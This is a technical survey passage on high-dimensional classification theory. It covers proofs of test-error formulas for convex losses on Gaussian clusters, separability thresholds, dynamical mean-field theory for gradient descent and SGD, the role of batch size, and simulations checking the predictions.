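Mai and Liao (2020), in *High Dimensional Classification via Regularized and Unregularized Empirical Risk Minimization*, gave a similar proof for two clusters that share an arbitrary covariance matrix. They assume a convex loss with three continuous derivatives. This excludes the hinge loss, though smooth losses can approximate it. For round clusters, their theorem implies that each trained weight is a multiple of the true entry plus Gaussian noise.

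The earlier result that squared loss is the best unpenalised convex loss comes from their formulas. Squared loss also beats any linear combination of the classifiers from the other losses. Even with a ridge penalty tuned for each loss, no loss that satisfies their assumptions gives a lower test error than squared loss. These results depend heavily on the data being a Gaussian mixture. In the noiseless teacher-student model, Aubin and colleagues found that tuned ridge regression never comes close to the Bayes-optimal error, while tuned logistic regression comes extremely close.

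Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, combined leave-one-out with AMP to analyse the unpenalised logistic loss. Their labels come from a noisy logistic teacher, so minimising this loss is maximum-likelihood estimation under the correct model. At $\alpha=5$, with a teacher output of variance 5, their theorem gives trained weights centred at 1.499 times the true ones, whereas classical theory predicts almost no bias. The standard deviation is 4.74, compared with 2.66 from the classical formula.

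The factor of 1.5 makes the classifier overconfident by pushing its predicted probabilities towards 0 and 1, but it doesn't affect the test error, which depends only on the direction of the weights. The extra noise does affect the test error, because it leaves the weights about 32 degrees away from the teacher.

The table lists what each theorem covers.

| Theorem | Data | Loss | Penalty | Method |
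| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mignacco and colleagues | two round clusters | any convex | ridge | Gaussian comparison |
| Aubin and colleagues | teacher-student model | any convex | ridge | Gaussian comparison |
| Salehi and colleagues | noisy logistic teacher | logistic | convex sum over weights | Gaussian comparison |
| Sur and Candès | noisy logistic teacher | logistic | none | AMP and leave-one-out |
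| Mai and Liao | two clusters, shared covariance | smooth convex | ridge or none | leave-one-out |
| Loureiro and colleagues | fixed number of clusters, general covariances | convex, with a strictly convex objective | convex | AMP |

The last row also includes the L1 case from the replica section, but only for strictly convex losses. The hinge loss is not strictly convex, so it is included with a ridge penalty, which makes the objective strictly convex, but not with an L1 penalty.

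### The separability threshold

The theorem of Sur and Candès holds only when $\alpha$ is large enough for a minimiser to exist, which requires that no plane can separate the training set. On separable data, the logistic loss has no minimum at finite weights.

For labels that are independent fair coin flips, the threshold is $\alpha=2$. Thomas Cover's 1965 counting argument shows that, for any inputs in general position, the probability of separation equals the probability of fewer than $d$ heads in $n-1$ fair coin tosses. This probability is exactly one half at $n=2d$. In 1,000 dimensions, it falls from about 99% at 1,900 examples to 1.5% at 2,100.

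A geometric argument gives the same threshold and also extends to labels that depend on the inputs. The $n$ margins of a weight vector $w$ form a vector in $n$-dimensional space. As $w$ varies, these vectors fill a $d$-dimensional subspace, and the data are separable if this subspace enters the region where all coordinates are positive. With Gaussian inputs and random labels, the subspace has a random orientation. It typically enters a convex cone only if its dimension plus the cone's effective dimension exceeds $n$. The effective dimension is the mean squared length of a standard normal vector after projection onto the cone. For the positive region, the projection sets the negative coordinates to zero, so the effective dimension is $n/2$. Separation therefore needs $d>n/2$, or $\alpha<2$.

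Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, used convex geometry of this kind to find the threshold for a logistic teacher. For balanced labels it is

$$\frac1{\alpha^*}=\min_t\ \mathbb E\big[(tV_1-Z_1)_+^2\big],$$

where $V_1$ is the label times the input's coordinate along the teacher, $Z_1$ is an independent standard normal variable, and $(x)_+$ means $\max(x,0)$. Setting $t=0$ gives one half, so a dependence between inputs and labels can only raise $\alpha^*$ above 2. Substituting $V_1=1+\sqrt\Delta\,\zeta$, with $\zeta$ standard normal, reproduces the earlier threshold for two clusters. A noiseless teacher separates every training set it labels, so in that model the threshold is infinite.

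Correlations between the inputs do not change the separability threshold for the logistic teacher at a given variance of its output, because an invertible linear map of the inputs turns one separating plane into another. The transition has a width of order $1/\sqrt n$. Candès and Sur checked the predicted threshold on simulated data sets of 4,000 examples. With 90% positive labels, the predicted threshold is $\alpha\approx3.9$. Every data set was separable below about 3.6, and none was separable above about 4.2.

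### Training on separable data

The running example, at $\alpha=2$, lies well below its threshold of 6.7, where the replica equations lead to the maximum-margin classifier as $\lambda\to0$. Gaussian comparison also proves the properties of this classifier directly. Fix the length of the weights at $C=1$ and ask whether all training margins can be at least $\kappa$. In the limit they can if some overlap $m$ satisfies

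$$\alpha\,\mathbb E\big[(\kappa-h)_+^2\big]\le\Delta(1-m^2),$$

where $h$ is normal with mean $m$ and variance $\Delta$. The two sides are again the displacement needed and the displacement available, and at $\kappa=0$ this is the earlier separability condition. In the running example, the largest possible $\kappa$ is about 0.42, compared with a distance of 1 from each cluster centre to the ideal boundary.

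Montanari and colleagues used Gaussian comparison in 2019 to prove error formulas for the maximum-margin classifier. The same year, Deng and colleagues applied the method to the unpenalised logistic loss on two equal clusters. Mignacco and colleagues credit Deng and colleagues with the separability condition for that case.

At a large margin $v$, the slope of the logistic loss is close to $-e^{-v}$, so as gradient descent increases the weights, the examples with the smallest margins contribute nearly all of the gradient. The weights end up pointing along a positive combination of these examples, which characterises the maximum-margin direction. Soudry and colleagues proved this convergence for gradient descent on separable data, and Mignacco and colleagues use it to interpret their curves below the threshold. Although the unpenalised loss has no minimiser there, the replica prediction for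 $\lambda\to0$ gives the errors that unpenalised gradient descent approaches after very long training, with a test error of about 0.167 in the running example.

Training must be very long to approach the maximum-margin classifier, because the gradient shrinks exponentially with the length of the weights. The length therefore grows only like the logarithm of training time, so squaring the training time only doubles it. Convergence is also slow as the ridge penalty decreases. At $\Delta=1$ and $\alpha=2$, Mignacco and colleagues found that the logistic loss had still not reached its limiting test error at a penalty near $10^{-10}$. A classifier trained for a few thousand steps may therefore have a test error well away from the maximum-margin value, and predicting the test error before convergence requires DMFT.

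### Where the proofs stop

All of these theorems keep $\alpha$ fixed as $n$ and $d$ grow, and all need convexity, though for different reasons. Comparison arguments use it to exchange minimum and maximum, while AMP and leave-one-out arguments use it to conclude that weights with a small gradient are close to the minimiser. Gordon's inequality also requires Gaussian inputs, because it is a statement about Gaussian processes, but the loss can have a kink. Leave-one-out arguments depend less on the exact distribution of the inputs and more on the smoothness of the loss.

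Some replica formulas for convex problems have not yet been proved. Aubin and colleagues give equations for general convex losses and penalties in the teacher-student model, but they prove only the ridge case. They expect the comparison argument to extend to the other cases, which seems likely because Salehi and colleagues had already handled other penalties for the logistic loss.

Proof methods are much more limited without convexity. Gordon's inequality still gives a lower bound on the training objective, and the bound is tight in some problems. In a May 2026 survey, Maleki and colleagues describe cases, the replica-symmetric ones, in which AMP converges despite a non-convex loss and supplies the matching upper bound. In other cases AMP may not converge, and they ask whether a different algorithm could find the global minimiser and replace AMP in the proof. Mihailo Stojnic has tightened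 Gordon's bound for several non-convex problems with a technique called lifting, but Maleki and colleagues would like a version as easy to use as the CGMT. They would also like to see leave-one-out extended beyond convex losses.

There is no general comparison theorem for matrices of weights, even in the convex case. The AMP proof of Loureiro and colleagues already covers many multiclass classification problems, so the missing theorem limits the available proof tools more than the results. For correlated Gaussian inputs, according to the survey, theorems exist for some popular methods, but the equations involve the whole covariance matrix, which makes it hard to draw practical conclusions from them or compare methods.

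## Proofs for the course of training, and the effect of batch size

Mathematicians have proved the DMFT equations for gradient descent in two ways. The first is to rewrite gradient descent as approximate message passing, for which state evolution had already been proved. The second is to work directly with the noise in the data and track how much of it training has revealed. Both methods extend to mini-batch training, where the limiting equations depend on how the batch size compares with $n$.

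### Gradient descent as message passing with memory

Under gradient descent, an example's earlier pushes on the weights remain in its margin, whereas AMP subtracts them at every step. Celentano, Cheng and Montanari (2021), in *The high-dimensional asymptotics of first order methods with random data*, use this difference to convert one algorithm into the other. In the notation of the two clusters, take the margins $r_\mu(t)$ from an ordinary gradient descent run and define

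$$\omega_\mu(t) = r_\mu(t) + \eta\Delta\sum_{s<t}\chi(t,s)\,\ell'(r_\mu(s)).$$

The sum cancels the example's own past influence. A similar formula on the weight side cancels the part of each weight's push that comes from its own earlier values. The corrected quantities are the iterates of an AMP algorithm whose update functions may use all earlier iterates. By state evolution, $\omega_\mu(0),\dots,\omega_\mu(t)$ behave across examples like draws from a Gaussian process with mean $m(t)$ and covariance $\Delta C(t,t')$. This is the process $h(t)$ of the cavity argument, and solving the definition of $\omega_\mu(t)$ for $r_\mu(t)$ gives the DMFT equation for a typical training example.

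The conversion also implies a limit on what gradient descent can achieve. Any algorithm that only multiplies by the data matrix and its transpose, with simple functions in between, can be rewritten as AMP followed by some processing. So under suitable assumptions, no such algorithm can estimate the true direction better than the best AMP algorithm with the same number of steps.

So far the step size $\eta$ has been fixed. To reach gradient flow, Celentano and colleagues let $\eta$ go to zero after $d$ has gone to infinity, which requires two estimates. The easier one bounds the distance between gradient descent with small steps and gradient flow, uniformly in $d$. It relies on the curvature staying bounded, as it does for squared loss in the running example, where the largest eigenvalue of $\alpha\hat S$ stays near 2.9 however large $d$ is.

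The harder estimate, for the equations themselves, uses a map that takes a guess for the kernels, solves the two processes, and averages to get new kernels. Celentano and colleagues prove that this map brings any two guesses closer together, in a suitable distance, so the equations have exactly one solution, the set of kernels that the map leaves unchanged. The map hardly changes the kernels of the small-step equations, so they must lie close to that solution. Mignacco and colleagues iterate the same map numerically, so the theorem also gives some assurance that their iterations converge, apart from sampling noise.

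The theorem covers any training time that stays fixed as $d$ grows. For a convex loss with a ridge penalty, this is enough to describe the end of training, because gradient flow shrinks the distance to the minimiser at least as fast as $e^{-\lambda t}$ in every dimension. A long enough fixed time therefore brings $m$ and $C$ as close as we like to their replica values. The connection between training and the replica predictions is weaker for non-convex losses. Celentano and colleagues prove that some resting points of the dynamical equations correspond to replica-symmetric solutions, but they leave open when training ends at one.

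### Conditioning on what training has revealed

Gerbelot, Troiani and colleagues (2022), in *Rigorous dynamical mean field theory for stochastic gradient descent methods*, avoid going through AMP. They begin with an artificial case in which every step uses $n$ new examples. Let $Z$ be the noise matrix at one step. The margins depend on $Z$ only through the product $Zw(t)$. Since a Gaussian matrix acts independently on perpendicular directions, knowing $Zw(t)$ does not change the distribution of $Z$ on directions perpendicular to $w(t)$.

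The gradient multiplies the slopes of the losses by $Z^\top$. The revealed part of $Z$ contributes a vector along $w(t)$, and the rest contributes fresh Gaussian noise. To find the length of the first contribution, Gerbelot and colleagues use Stein's lemma, $\mathbb E[g f(g)]=\mathbb E[f'(g)]$ for a standard normal $g$. For the two clusters, the argument gives

$$w(t+\eta)=\big(1-\eta\lambda-\eta\alpha\Delta\,\mathbb E[\ell''(h(t))]\big)\,w(t)-\eta\alpha\,\mathbb E[\ell'(h(t))]\,v+\eta\,u(t),$$

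where $u(t)$ has variance $\alpha\Delta\,\mathbb E[\ell'(h(t))^2]$ and is independent from step to step. With squared loss, this recursion reproduces the earlier values for a second step on fresh examples. It also explains the ridge-like penalty that training generates by itself: this is the part of the gradient's noise that points along the current weights.

When training reuses examples, $Z$ is the same at every step, and each step reveals how it acts on one more direction in weight space and one more in example space. The proof splits the new weight vector into a combination of earlier ones and a perpendicular remainder. $Z$ acts as fresh noise on the remainder, while applying it to the combination gives products already computed at earlier steps, which become the memory terms. Gerbelot and colleagues show by induction over the steps that the coefficients converge to the response functions.

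The induction also shows why the number of steps has to stay fixed as $d$ grows. After 60 steps in 1,000 dimensions, training has revealed the noise in only about 60 of the 1,000 weight directions. If the number of steps grew in proportion to $d$, there might be little fresh noise left.

### Momentum, added noise and L1 penalties

Gerbelot and colleagues let each step depend on all earlier changes in the weights, so their theorem covers several variants of gradient descent:

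- Heavy-ball momentum adds a multiple of the previous change to the current one, which is already of the permitted form.
- Nesterov acceleration runs two coupled sequences of weights. The proof treats them as two columns of one matrix.
- Langevin dynamics adds independent noise to every weight at every step. In the limit, this only increases the variance of $u(t)$.

They also allow a general noise covariance $\Sigma$. Substituting $\tilde w=\Sigma^{1/2}w$ makes the noise equally strong in all directions and moves $\Sigma$ into the penalty. The equation for a typical example keeps its form, but the weights no longer separate, so their equation remains a $d$-dimensional recursion driven by Gaussian noise. As with the replica equations for correlated noise, working in the eigenvector basis of $\Sigma$ separates the weights if the penalty is ridge.

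Gradient descent itself is awkward for an L1 penalty because the penalty has a kink at zero. The usual replacement is proximal gradient descent, which takes a gradient step on the loss alone and then applies the proximal operator of the penalty to each weight. Here the data enter inside the proximal operator, so the update is not of the form that Gerbelot and colleagues treat. It does fit the reduction to AMP, since it still alternates multiplications by the data matrix with functions of single entries. For a fixed number of steps, the typical weight then follows

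$$w(t+\eta)=S_{\eta\lambda}\Big(w(t)-\eta\Big[\alpha\,\mathbb E[\ell'(r(t))]\,v+\alpha\Delta\sum_{s\le t}G(t,s)\,w(s)-u(t)\Big]\Big),$$

where $S_{\eta\lambda}$ moves a number towards zero by $\eta\lambda$ and sets it to zero if it is smaller than that. The equation for a typical example does not change. Computing the response function $\chi$ now requires an average over weights, because a push leaves no trace in a weight that the operator sets to zero.

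### Fresh examples at every step

In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), each step uses only a batch of examples. Suppose that each selected example changes the weights by $-\eta\,\ell'(r_\mu)\,a_\mu/\sqrt d$. Many papers average over the batch instead of summing, and their learning rate divided by the batch size then plays the role of $\eta$. The equation for a typical training margin becomes

$$r(t)=h(t)-\eta\Delta\sum_{s<t}\sigma(s)\,\chi(t,s)\,\ell'(r(s)),$$

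where $\sigma(s)$ is 1 if step $s$ selected the example and 0 if not. Full-batch training has $\sigma(s)=1$ throughout.

In one-pass training, an example has never been selected before its own step, so the sum is empty and its margin is a fresh margin $h$. No memory is left, and $m$ and $C$ obey closed differential equations. Let $\tau$ be the number of examples used so far, divided by $d$. A single example changes $m$ and $C$ by amounts of order $1/d$, and over many steps the random parts of these changes average out. Without a penalty,

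$$\frac{dm}{d\tau}=-\eta\,\mathbb E\big[(1+\sqrt\Delta\,\zeta)\,\ell'(h)\big],\qquad \frac{dC}{d\tau}=-2\eta\,\mathbb E[h\,\ell'(h)]+\eta^2\Delta\,\mathbb E[\ell'(h)^2],$$

where $\zeta$ is again the example's noise along the true direction. Since $h$ is normal with mean $m$ and variance $\Delta C$, the right-hand sides involve nothing else.

David Saad and Sara Solla derived equations of this kind in 1995, and proofs followed more than twenty years later. Collins-Woodfin and Seroussi (2026), in *Exact Dynamics of Multi-class Stochastic Gradient Descent*, prove a version for Gaussian clusters whose covariances can differ but must share eigenvectors. The number of clusters may grow like $\log d$. The equations follow the weights' component along every eigenvector, because two overlaps no longer suffice in that setting. With high probability, a training run differs from the solution by at most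 order $d^{-\varepsilon}$, for any $\varepsilon<1/2$, throughout a fixed range of $\tau$.

The term with $\eta^2$ comes from the noise of individual examples. Without it, the equations would describe gradient flow on the expected loss. For squared loss in the running example, $m$ approaches $2/3$ and $C$ approaches

$$C=\frac{4/9+\eta/18}{1-\eta/4}.$$

These values give a cosine of 1 with the true direction only as $\eta\to0$. The test error levels off at 0.087 for $\eta=0.2$ and at 0.124 for $\eta=1$, no matter how many fresh examples are used. Reaching the oracle error of 0.079 requires lowering the learning rate during training.

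Collins-Woodfin and Seroussi study the logistic loss on two clusters with no noise in some directions, which contain a quarter of the squared distance between the centres. The expected loss falls like $1/\tau$. The weights first turn towards $v$ and later, much more slowly, towards its noise-free part, so their cosine with $v$ approaches one half. By contrast, with equal noise in all directions, the loss stays above a positive constant. The results for unequal noise depend on a technical assumption that the authors support with simulations but do not prove.

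They find a similar division when, in direction $j$, the noise variance is $(j/d)^a$ and the centre's squared component is proportional to $(j/d)^b$. The oracle error depends on the sum over directions of the squared centre component divided by the variance, which in the limit is proportional to $\int_0^1 x^{b-a}\,dx$. This integral is finite only for $a<b+1$, and the loss then cannot reach zero. For larger $a$, the overlap keeps growing, and under further assumptions the loss decays like a power of $\tau$.

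### Batches that are a fixed fraction of the data

Gerbelot and colleagues prove that if each step selects each example with probability $b$, independently of the other steps, the equation with random $\sigma(s)$ holds for any fixed number of steps. The covariance of the noise in the weight process also changes, to $\alpha\Delta\,\mathbb E[\sigma(t)\sigma(t')\,\ell'(r(t))\,\ell'(r(t'))]$. Mignacco and colleagues had derived these equations without a proof.

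In the running example, one step from zero with $b=1/2$ makes the weights proportional to the average over about half the training set. This is the averaging classifier at $\alpha=1$, which has a test error of 0.124 and an error of 0.042 on the selected examples. The unselected examples have not influenced the weights, so their error equals the test error, 0.124. The error over the whole training set is therefore 0.083.

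At the second step, a new half-batch shares only about a quarter of the training set with the first. For squared loss with $\eta=0.2$, this lowers the correlation between the noise terms $u(0)$ and $u(\eta)$ from 0.85 to 0.45. Early in training, small batches are therefore less likely to keep pushing a weight in the same wrong direction, which is one reason short runs of SGD resemble one-pass training.

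Physicists have also studied persistent SGD, in which the batch remains a fixed fraction of the data but examples enter and leave it one at a time, so each stays selected for a while. The equations then have a continuous-time limit even though the batches are large. The theorem of Gerbelot and colleagues does not cover this case, because it requires the selection variables to be independent between steps.

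### Small batches over many passes

In practice, batches are usually a tiny fraction of the data, and training goes through the data many times. Fan and Wang, in *High-dimensional learning dynamics of multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in multi-index models*, prove what happens when the batch size $\kappa$ stays fixed or grows more slowly than the sample size $n$.

A step selects a given example with probability $\kappa/n$, and one pass over the data takes $n/\kappa$ steps. When $n/\kappa$ is large, the number of times that an example is selected during a pass follows a Poisson distribution with mean one. About 37% of the examples sit out any given pass, 37% take part once and 26% more than once. In the limit, the selection times of a typical example form a Poisson process, and

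$$r(t)=h(t)-\eta\Delta\sum_{s_j\le t}\chi(t,s_j)\,\ell'(r(s_j^-)),$$

where $s_1,s_2,\dots$ are the selection times and $s_j^-$ means just before the selection. The margin jumps at each of these times. A typical weight does not jump, because each push on it is small and it averages over pushes from all the examples. It feels the random selection through the covariance of $u$ and the altered margins.

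The batch size enters the equation only through $\eta$, the ratio of learning rate to batch size, so batches of one example and batches of $\sqrt n$ examples have the same limit if $\eta$ is the same. Experimenters had already observed that SGD seems to depend more on this ratio than on the batch size.

The theorem also shows how the randomness of SGD depends on the learning rate $\eta$ in high dimensions. One pass moves the weights about as far as gradient flow does in a time $\eta$, so SGD selects each example about $1/\eta$ times per unit of gradient-flow time. Each selection contributes an amount proportional to $\eta$, so the variance of their sum is proportional to $\eta$. As $\eta\to0$, the randomness disappears and SGD approaches gradient flow. At any fixed $\eta$, the two follow different curves, however large $n$ and $d$ are.

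For the proof, Fan and Wang cut training into short intervals, each a small fraction $\delta$ of a pass. Within an interval, they compute all slopes from the weights at its start. The interval's pushes then add up to a single step,

$$-\eta\sum_{\mu} N_\mu\,\ell'(r_\mu)\,\frac{a_\mu}{\sqrt d},$$

where $N_\mu$ counts the selections of example $\mu$. This step has the form that the reduction to AMP requires, with the random counts as extra inputs. They then show that the mean squared error in the weights from freezing the slopes is at most proportional to $\delta$, once $n$ and $d$ have gone to infinity.

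When examples are selected at Poisson times, the response function $G$ needs a new definition. Shifting an example's margin at a single instant almost never has an effect, because the example is almost never selected at that instant. Fan and Wang therefore define $G$ through the response to a shift spread over an interval.

All this assumes that each batch is a new random draw from the whole training set. Much training software instead shuffles the data and goes through it in order, so each example is used exactly once per pass and only the timing is random. Fan and Wang expect their method to extend to such schemes, with different and usually more complicated equations.

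### The Brownian approximation

An older simplification replaces SGD by a stochastic differential equation whose steps have the same mean and covariance. In the equation for a typical example, this replaces the Poisson jumps by a steady drift plus Brownian noise:

$$r(t)=h(t)-\Delta\int_0^t\chi(t,s)\,\ell'(r(s))\,\big(ds+\sqrt\eta\,dB(s)\big),$$

with $t$ measured in gradient-flow time. Nishiyama and Imaizumi prove an equivalent set of equations for the stochastic differential equation. They do not prove that SGD itself follows them, and Fan and Wang show that in general it does not.

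In the running example with squared loss, $\eta=1$ and zero initial weights, selecting an example raises its margin by roughly $\eta\Delta=0.5$. After a tenth of the first pass, about 90% of the examples have not been selected and have contributed nothing to their own margins. Most of the others have contributed about 0.5. Under the Brownian approximation, every example instead has an approximately normal contribution with mean 0.05 and standard deviation 0.16. The mean and variance match the Poisson case, but more than a third of the contributions are negative, which would correspond to a negative number of selections.

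Despite this discrepancy, the two descriptions predict the same test error for squared loss at any learning rate. The slope of the squared loss is linear in the margin, so the equations for $m$, $C$ and the average training loss involve only means and covariances, which are the same in both descriptions. With the logistic loss, the next update depends on a nonlinear function of the margin. Its average therefore depends on the margin's whole distribution, and the two predictions diverge as $\eta$ grows.

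Even for squared loss, the agreement does not extend to the training error, which counts negative margins and so depends on more than their mean and variance. Fan and Wang saw this in simulations of a linear model, where the overlap, weight length and training loss matched but the fraction of outputs within a fixed range did not.

Nishiyama and Imaizumi's theorem also holds only for a limited time when there is noise and the slope is nonlinear. Their rough lower bound on this time is proportional to $\alpha^2$ divided by the square of the noise level, so doubling the noise reduces the bound to a quarter. They believe the limit is an artefact of the proof. Fan and Wang's results support this, because those results cover the same stochastic differential equation over any fixed number of passes.

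### Squared loss and the Volterra equations

For squared loss, the calculation reduces to Volterra equations, in which an unknown function's value at each time depends on an integral over its earlier values. Courtney Paquette and co-workers derived these equations for linear regression using random matrix theory, and Nishiyama and Imaizumi recovered them from DMFT. The same argument works for the two clusters.

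Let $L(t)$ be the mean squared distance of the training margins from 1, which is twice the average training loss, and let the subscript 0 mark the values under gradient flow. Without a penalty,

$$L(t)=L_0(t)+\eta\int_0^t k_2(t-s)\,L(s)\,ds,\qquad C(t)=C_0(t)+\eta\int_0^t k_1(t-s)\,L(s)\,ds,$$

$$k_1(t)=\int\rho(x)\,x\,e^{-2xt}\,dx,\qquad k_2(t)=\frac1\alpha\int\rho(x)\,x^2e^{-2xt}\,dx,$$

where $\rho$ is again the density of the eigenvalues of $\alpha\hat S$. At time $s$, random selection adds noise to the weights in proportion to the current training loss. Gradient descent then removes that noise at rate $x$ along a direction with eigenvalue $x$. The noise has no preferred sign along $v$, so $m(t)=m_0(t)$.

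For squared loss on round clusters, mini-batch noise leaves the overlap unchanged but lengthens the weights in useless directions. At equal gradient-flow time, SGD therefore has a higher test error than gradient flow throughout training, so the noise does not act as a helpful regulariser.

The integrals of the two kernels over all times are simple. For $\alpha>1$ they give, at the end of training,

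$$L=\frac{L_0}{1-\eta\Delta/2},\qquad C=C_0+\frac{\eta L}{2}.$$

Training diverges when $\eta$ reaches $2/\Delta$, which is 4 in the running example. This limit depends on the average noise variance per direction, whereas worst-case analyses of gradient methods use the largest eigenvalue. In the running example $L_0=1/6$, and the table shows the resulting test errors next to those of one-pass training.

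| Step per example $\eta$ | One pass, 2 examples per dimension | One pass, unlimited examples | Many passes over 2 examples per dimension |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| towards 0 | 0.103 | 0.079 | 0.186 |
| 0.2 | 0.104 | 0.087 | 0.187 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.124 | 0.197 |
| 2 | 0.180 | 0.186 | 0.216 |

Reusing examples increases the error far more than mini-batch noise does, unless the learning rate is large. At $\eta=0.2$, the noise adds only about 0.002 to the final error, while training to the end on the same 2,000 examples adds more than 0.08 compared with stopping after one pass. As $\alpha$ grows, the formulas for the last column approach those for unlimited fresh examples. Fan and Wang show more generally that their Poisson equations reduce to the one-pass equations in this limit, because repeated selections become rare.

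For $\alpha<1$, gradient flow instead fits every training example exactly, so $L_0$ goes to zero. If $\eta<2/\Delta$, $L$ also goes to zero, the noise vanishes with it, and SGD initialized at zero converges to the same classifier as gradient flow.

### What each theorem covers

The theorems differ in the data and losses they allow. In the table, the slope is the derivative of the loss.

| Theorem | Batch size | Inputs | Loss | Training time |
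| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Celentano and colleagues | all examples | independent entries, light tails | slope and its derivative change at a bounded rate | any fixed time |
| Gerbelot and colleagues | all, or a fixed fraction | Gaussian, general covariance | twice differentiable, slope grows at most like a power | any fixed number of steps |
| Fan and Wang | grows more slowly than $n$ | independent entries, finite moments | slope has two bounded derivatives | any fixed number of passes |
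| Nishiyama and Imaizumi | Brownian approximation | independent entries, light tails | slope and its first two derivatives change at a bounded rate | limited, unless the slope is linear or the noise is zero |
| Collins-Woodfin and Seroussi | one fresh example per step | Gaussian clusters with shared eigenvectors | at most quadratic growth, smooth after averaging | examples proportional to $d$ |

Fan and Wang's theorem now allows losses whose slopes grow linearly, such as squared loss, although Nishiyama and Imaizumi describe it as limited to bounded slopes.

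The first four theorems assume inputs with mean zero, but in the running example $a_\mu$ has mean $v/\sqrt d$, so applying them takes a small extra step. The mean affects training only through $m(t)$ and the average slope. For a fixed number of steps, one can replace both with their limits, apply the relevant theorem, and check step by step that the resulting error vanishes.

When the inputs are not Gaussian, the theorems for independent entries still give the distribution of the trained weights, but the test error formula $Q(m/\sqrt{\Delta C})$ also requires the margin of a fresh example to be normally distributed. By the central limit theorem, the margin is approximately normal if no small group of weights dominates.

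Labels from a noiseless teacher are a more serious omission, because the proofs treat the teacher's output as one more margin and the sign function jumps at zero. If a steep smooth function replaces the sign, the theorems apply at any fixed steepness, but their bounds worsen as the steepness grows. In Nishiyama and Imaizumi's estimate, the horizon shrinks with the seventh power of the constant that limits how fast the slope can change. The two-cluster model avoids this problem because its labels are independent of the noise.

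The fixed-time theorem also doesn't cover training times that grow with $d$. In the running example, a single step from zero gives an overlap of order one. But in some non-convex problems, a random start has an overlap of about $1/\sqrt d$, and the model learns nothing until a time of order $\log d$. Celentano and colleagues point to two later papers that use the theorem as a building block to analyse such cases.

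## Simulations on data that satisfy the assumptions

The theorems hold as the number of dimensions $d$ goes to infinity, and one can't tell from most of them how large $d$ must be for the predictions to be useful. To find out by simulation, one draws a training set from the assumed model, trains a classifier on it and plots its errors next to the predicted curves. For two balanced clusters, 500 dimensions are enough for a good match.

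### Two clusters in 500 dimensions

Mignacco and colleagues simulated the running example with $d=500$, and therefore 1,000 training examples. They used the logistic loss without a ridge penalty, a learning rate of 0.2 and random starting weights of variance 0.01. They ran full-batch gradient descent and persistent SGD, in which examples enter and leave the batch one at a time. The SGD batch contained on average 30% of the training set in one case and 10% in another. The simulated test errors and training accuracies lie close to the DMFT curves in all three cases.

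The test error first falls and then rises, even as the training accuracy keeps improving. It falls at first because the random starting weights add noise, and overfitting has already begun by the time the signal in the weights becomes larger than this noise. Training from zero gives the lowest test error at the first step.

Smaller batches move the minimum to later times and give a lower test error at the end of the plotted period. Mignacco and colleagues interpret this as regularisation, since ridge penalties of 0.1 and 1 have much the same effect on full-batch training, without the delay. Much of the resemblance follows from their update rule, which adds up the gradients of the active examples without dividing by their number. If a fraction $b$ is active, the average update is

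$$-\eta\Big[\lambda w + b\sum_\mu \ell'(v_\mu)\frac{y_\mu x_\mu}{\sqrt d}\Big] = -\eta b\Big[\frac{\lambda}{b}\,w + \sum_\mu \ell'(v_\mu)\frac{y_\mu x_\mu}{\sqrt d}\Big].$$

This is a full-batch step shortened by the factor $b$, with the larger ridge penalty $\lambda/b$. With $\lambda=0$, only the slowdown remains. At $b=0.1$, mini-batch training needs ten units of time to make the progress that full-batch training makes in one, on average, so a plot over a fixed period shows the small-batch run at an earlier stage of overfitting. Its lower final error is therefore probably due mostly to early stopping. That would also fit the result for squared loss, where mini-batch noise increases the test error at equal gradient-flow time.

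How long each example stays in the batch also matters. At $b=0.3$, Mignacco and colleagues compared average stays of about 14, 7 and 4 steps with ordinary SGD, where the average is 1.4. Shorter stays gave a lower minimum. With long stays, early training effectively uses a fixed set of 300 examples, and the Bayes-optimal error for 300 examples in 500 dimensions is 0.148, compared with 0.103 for all 1,000.

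### The size of the starting weights

In another set of full-batch runs at $d=500$, Mignacco and colleagues varied the variance $\omega$ of the starting weights from 0 to 5. The minimum of the test error gets worse as $\omega$ grows, in the simulations as in the theory. The effect after one step is larger than in the earlier calculation for squared loss, partly because the logistic loss has only half the slope at zero and so produces a weaker signal. The equations give these test errors after one step of logistic training with $\eta=0.2$:

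| Variance $\omega$ of the starting weights | Test error after one step |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.103 |
| 0.01 | 0.122 |
| 0.1 | 0.225 |
| 1 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.45 |

The runs with large starting weights need many more steps before the signal dominates. Without a penalty, all the runs eventually approach the same maximum-margin classifier, whatever their starting weights.

### Early stopping when the noise is uneven

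*Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (Buna, Liu and Rebeschini, 2026) studies early stopping without taking the proportional limit. In its simulations, 972 examples in 3,888 dimensions come from two Gaussian clusters, and 10% of the labels are flipped at random. The noise variance in the $i$-th direction falls as either $i^{-2}$ or $e^{-0.12i}$. Training uses the logistic loss and starts from zero weights. The test error again falls and then rises.

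The fall has a different cause here, because the weights start at zero rather than at random values. The first gradient step gives the averaging classifier, which estimates $v$ instead of the best direction $\Sigma^{-1}v$. Later steps move the weights toward $\Sigma^{-1}v$, and for a while this lowers the test error more than overfitting raises it. So the test error in the running example is lowest at the first step because the clusters are round and the weights start at zero.

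Buna and colleagues also prove rates for the excess error, which is the test error minus the lowest possible test error. For a variance of $i^{-2a}$, early stopping achieves a rate of $n^{-2a/(2a+1)}$, which is $n^{-2/3}$ in the first simulation, and no classifier has a better worst-case rate. By contrast, when $d$ grows like $n\log n$, every linear classifier that fits all the training labels has an excess error of at least order $1/\log n$. Halving that bound requires squaring the number of examples, whereas halving an error that falls as $n^{-2/3}$ requires fewer than three times as many.

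These rates and the stopping rule behind them leave out constant factors. The rule stops training once the weights reach four times the length of $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, where $\mu$ is the cluster centre, so using it requires knowing that length. In the running example, which lies outside the theorem's class of noise spectra, the rule would stop training at $\sqrt C=8$, but test error is lowest at the first step, where $\sqrt C=0.22$. DMFT can locate such a minimum exactly, but the proofs for correlated noise assume that the variances in different directions are not too unequal. In the simulation with variance $i^{-2}$, the largest variance is about 15 million times the smallest.

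### Reaching the end point

A static comparison checks the replica prediction against a classifier that has finished training. Without a penalty, gradient descent on separable data converges too slowly for this comparison. *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics* (Bao, 2026) reviews the known result that one minus the cosine between the weights and the maximum-margin direction shrinks roughly like $1/\log^2 t$.

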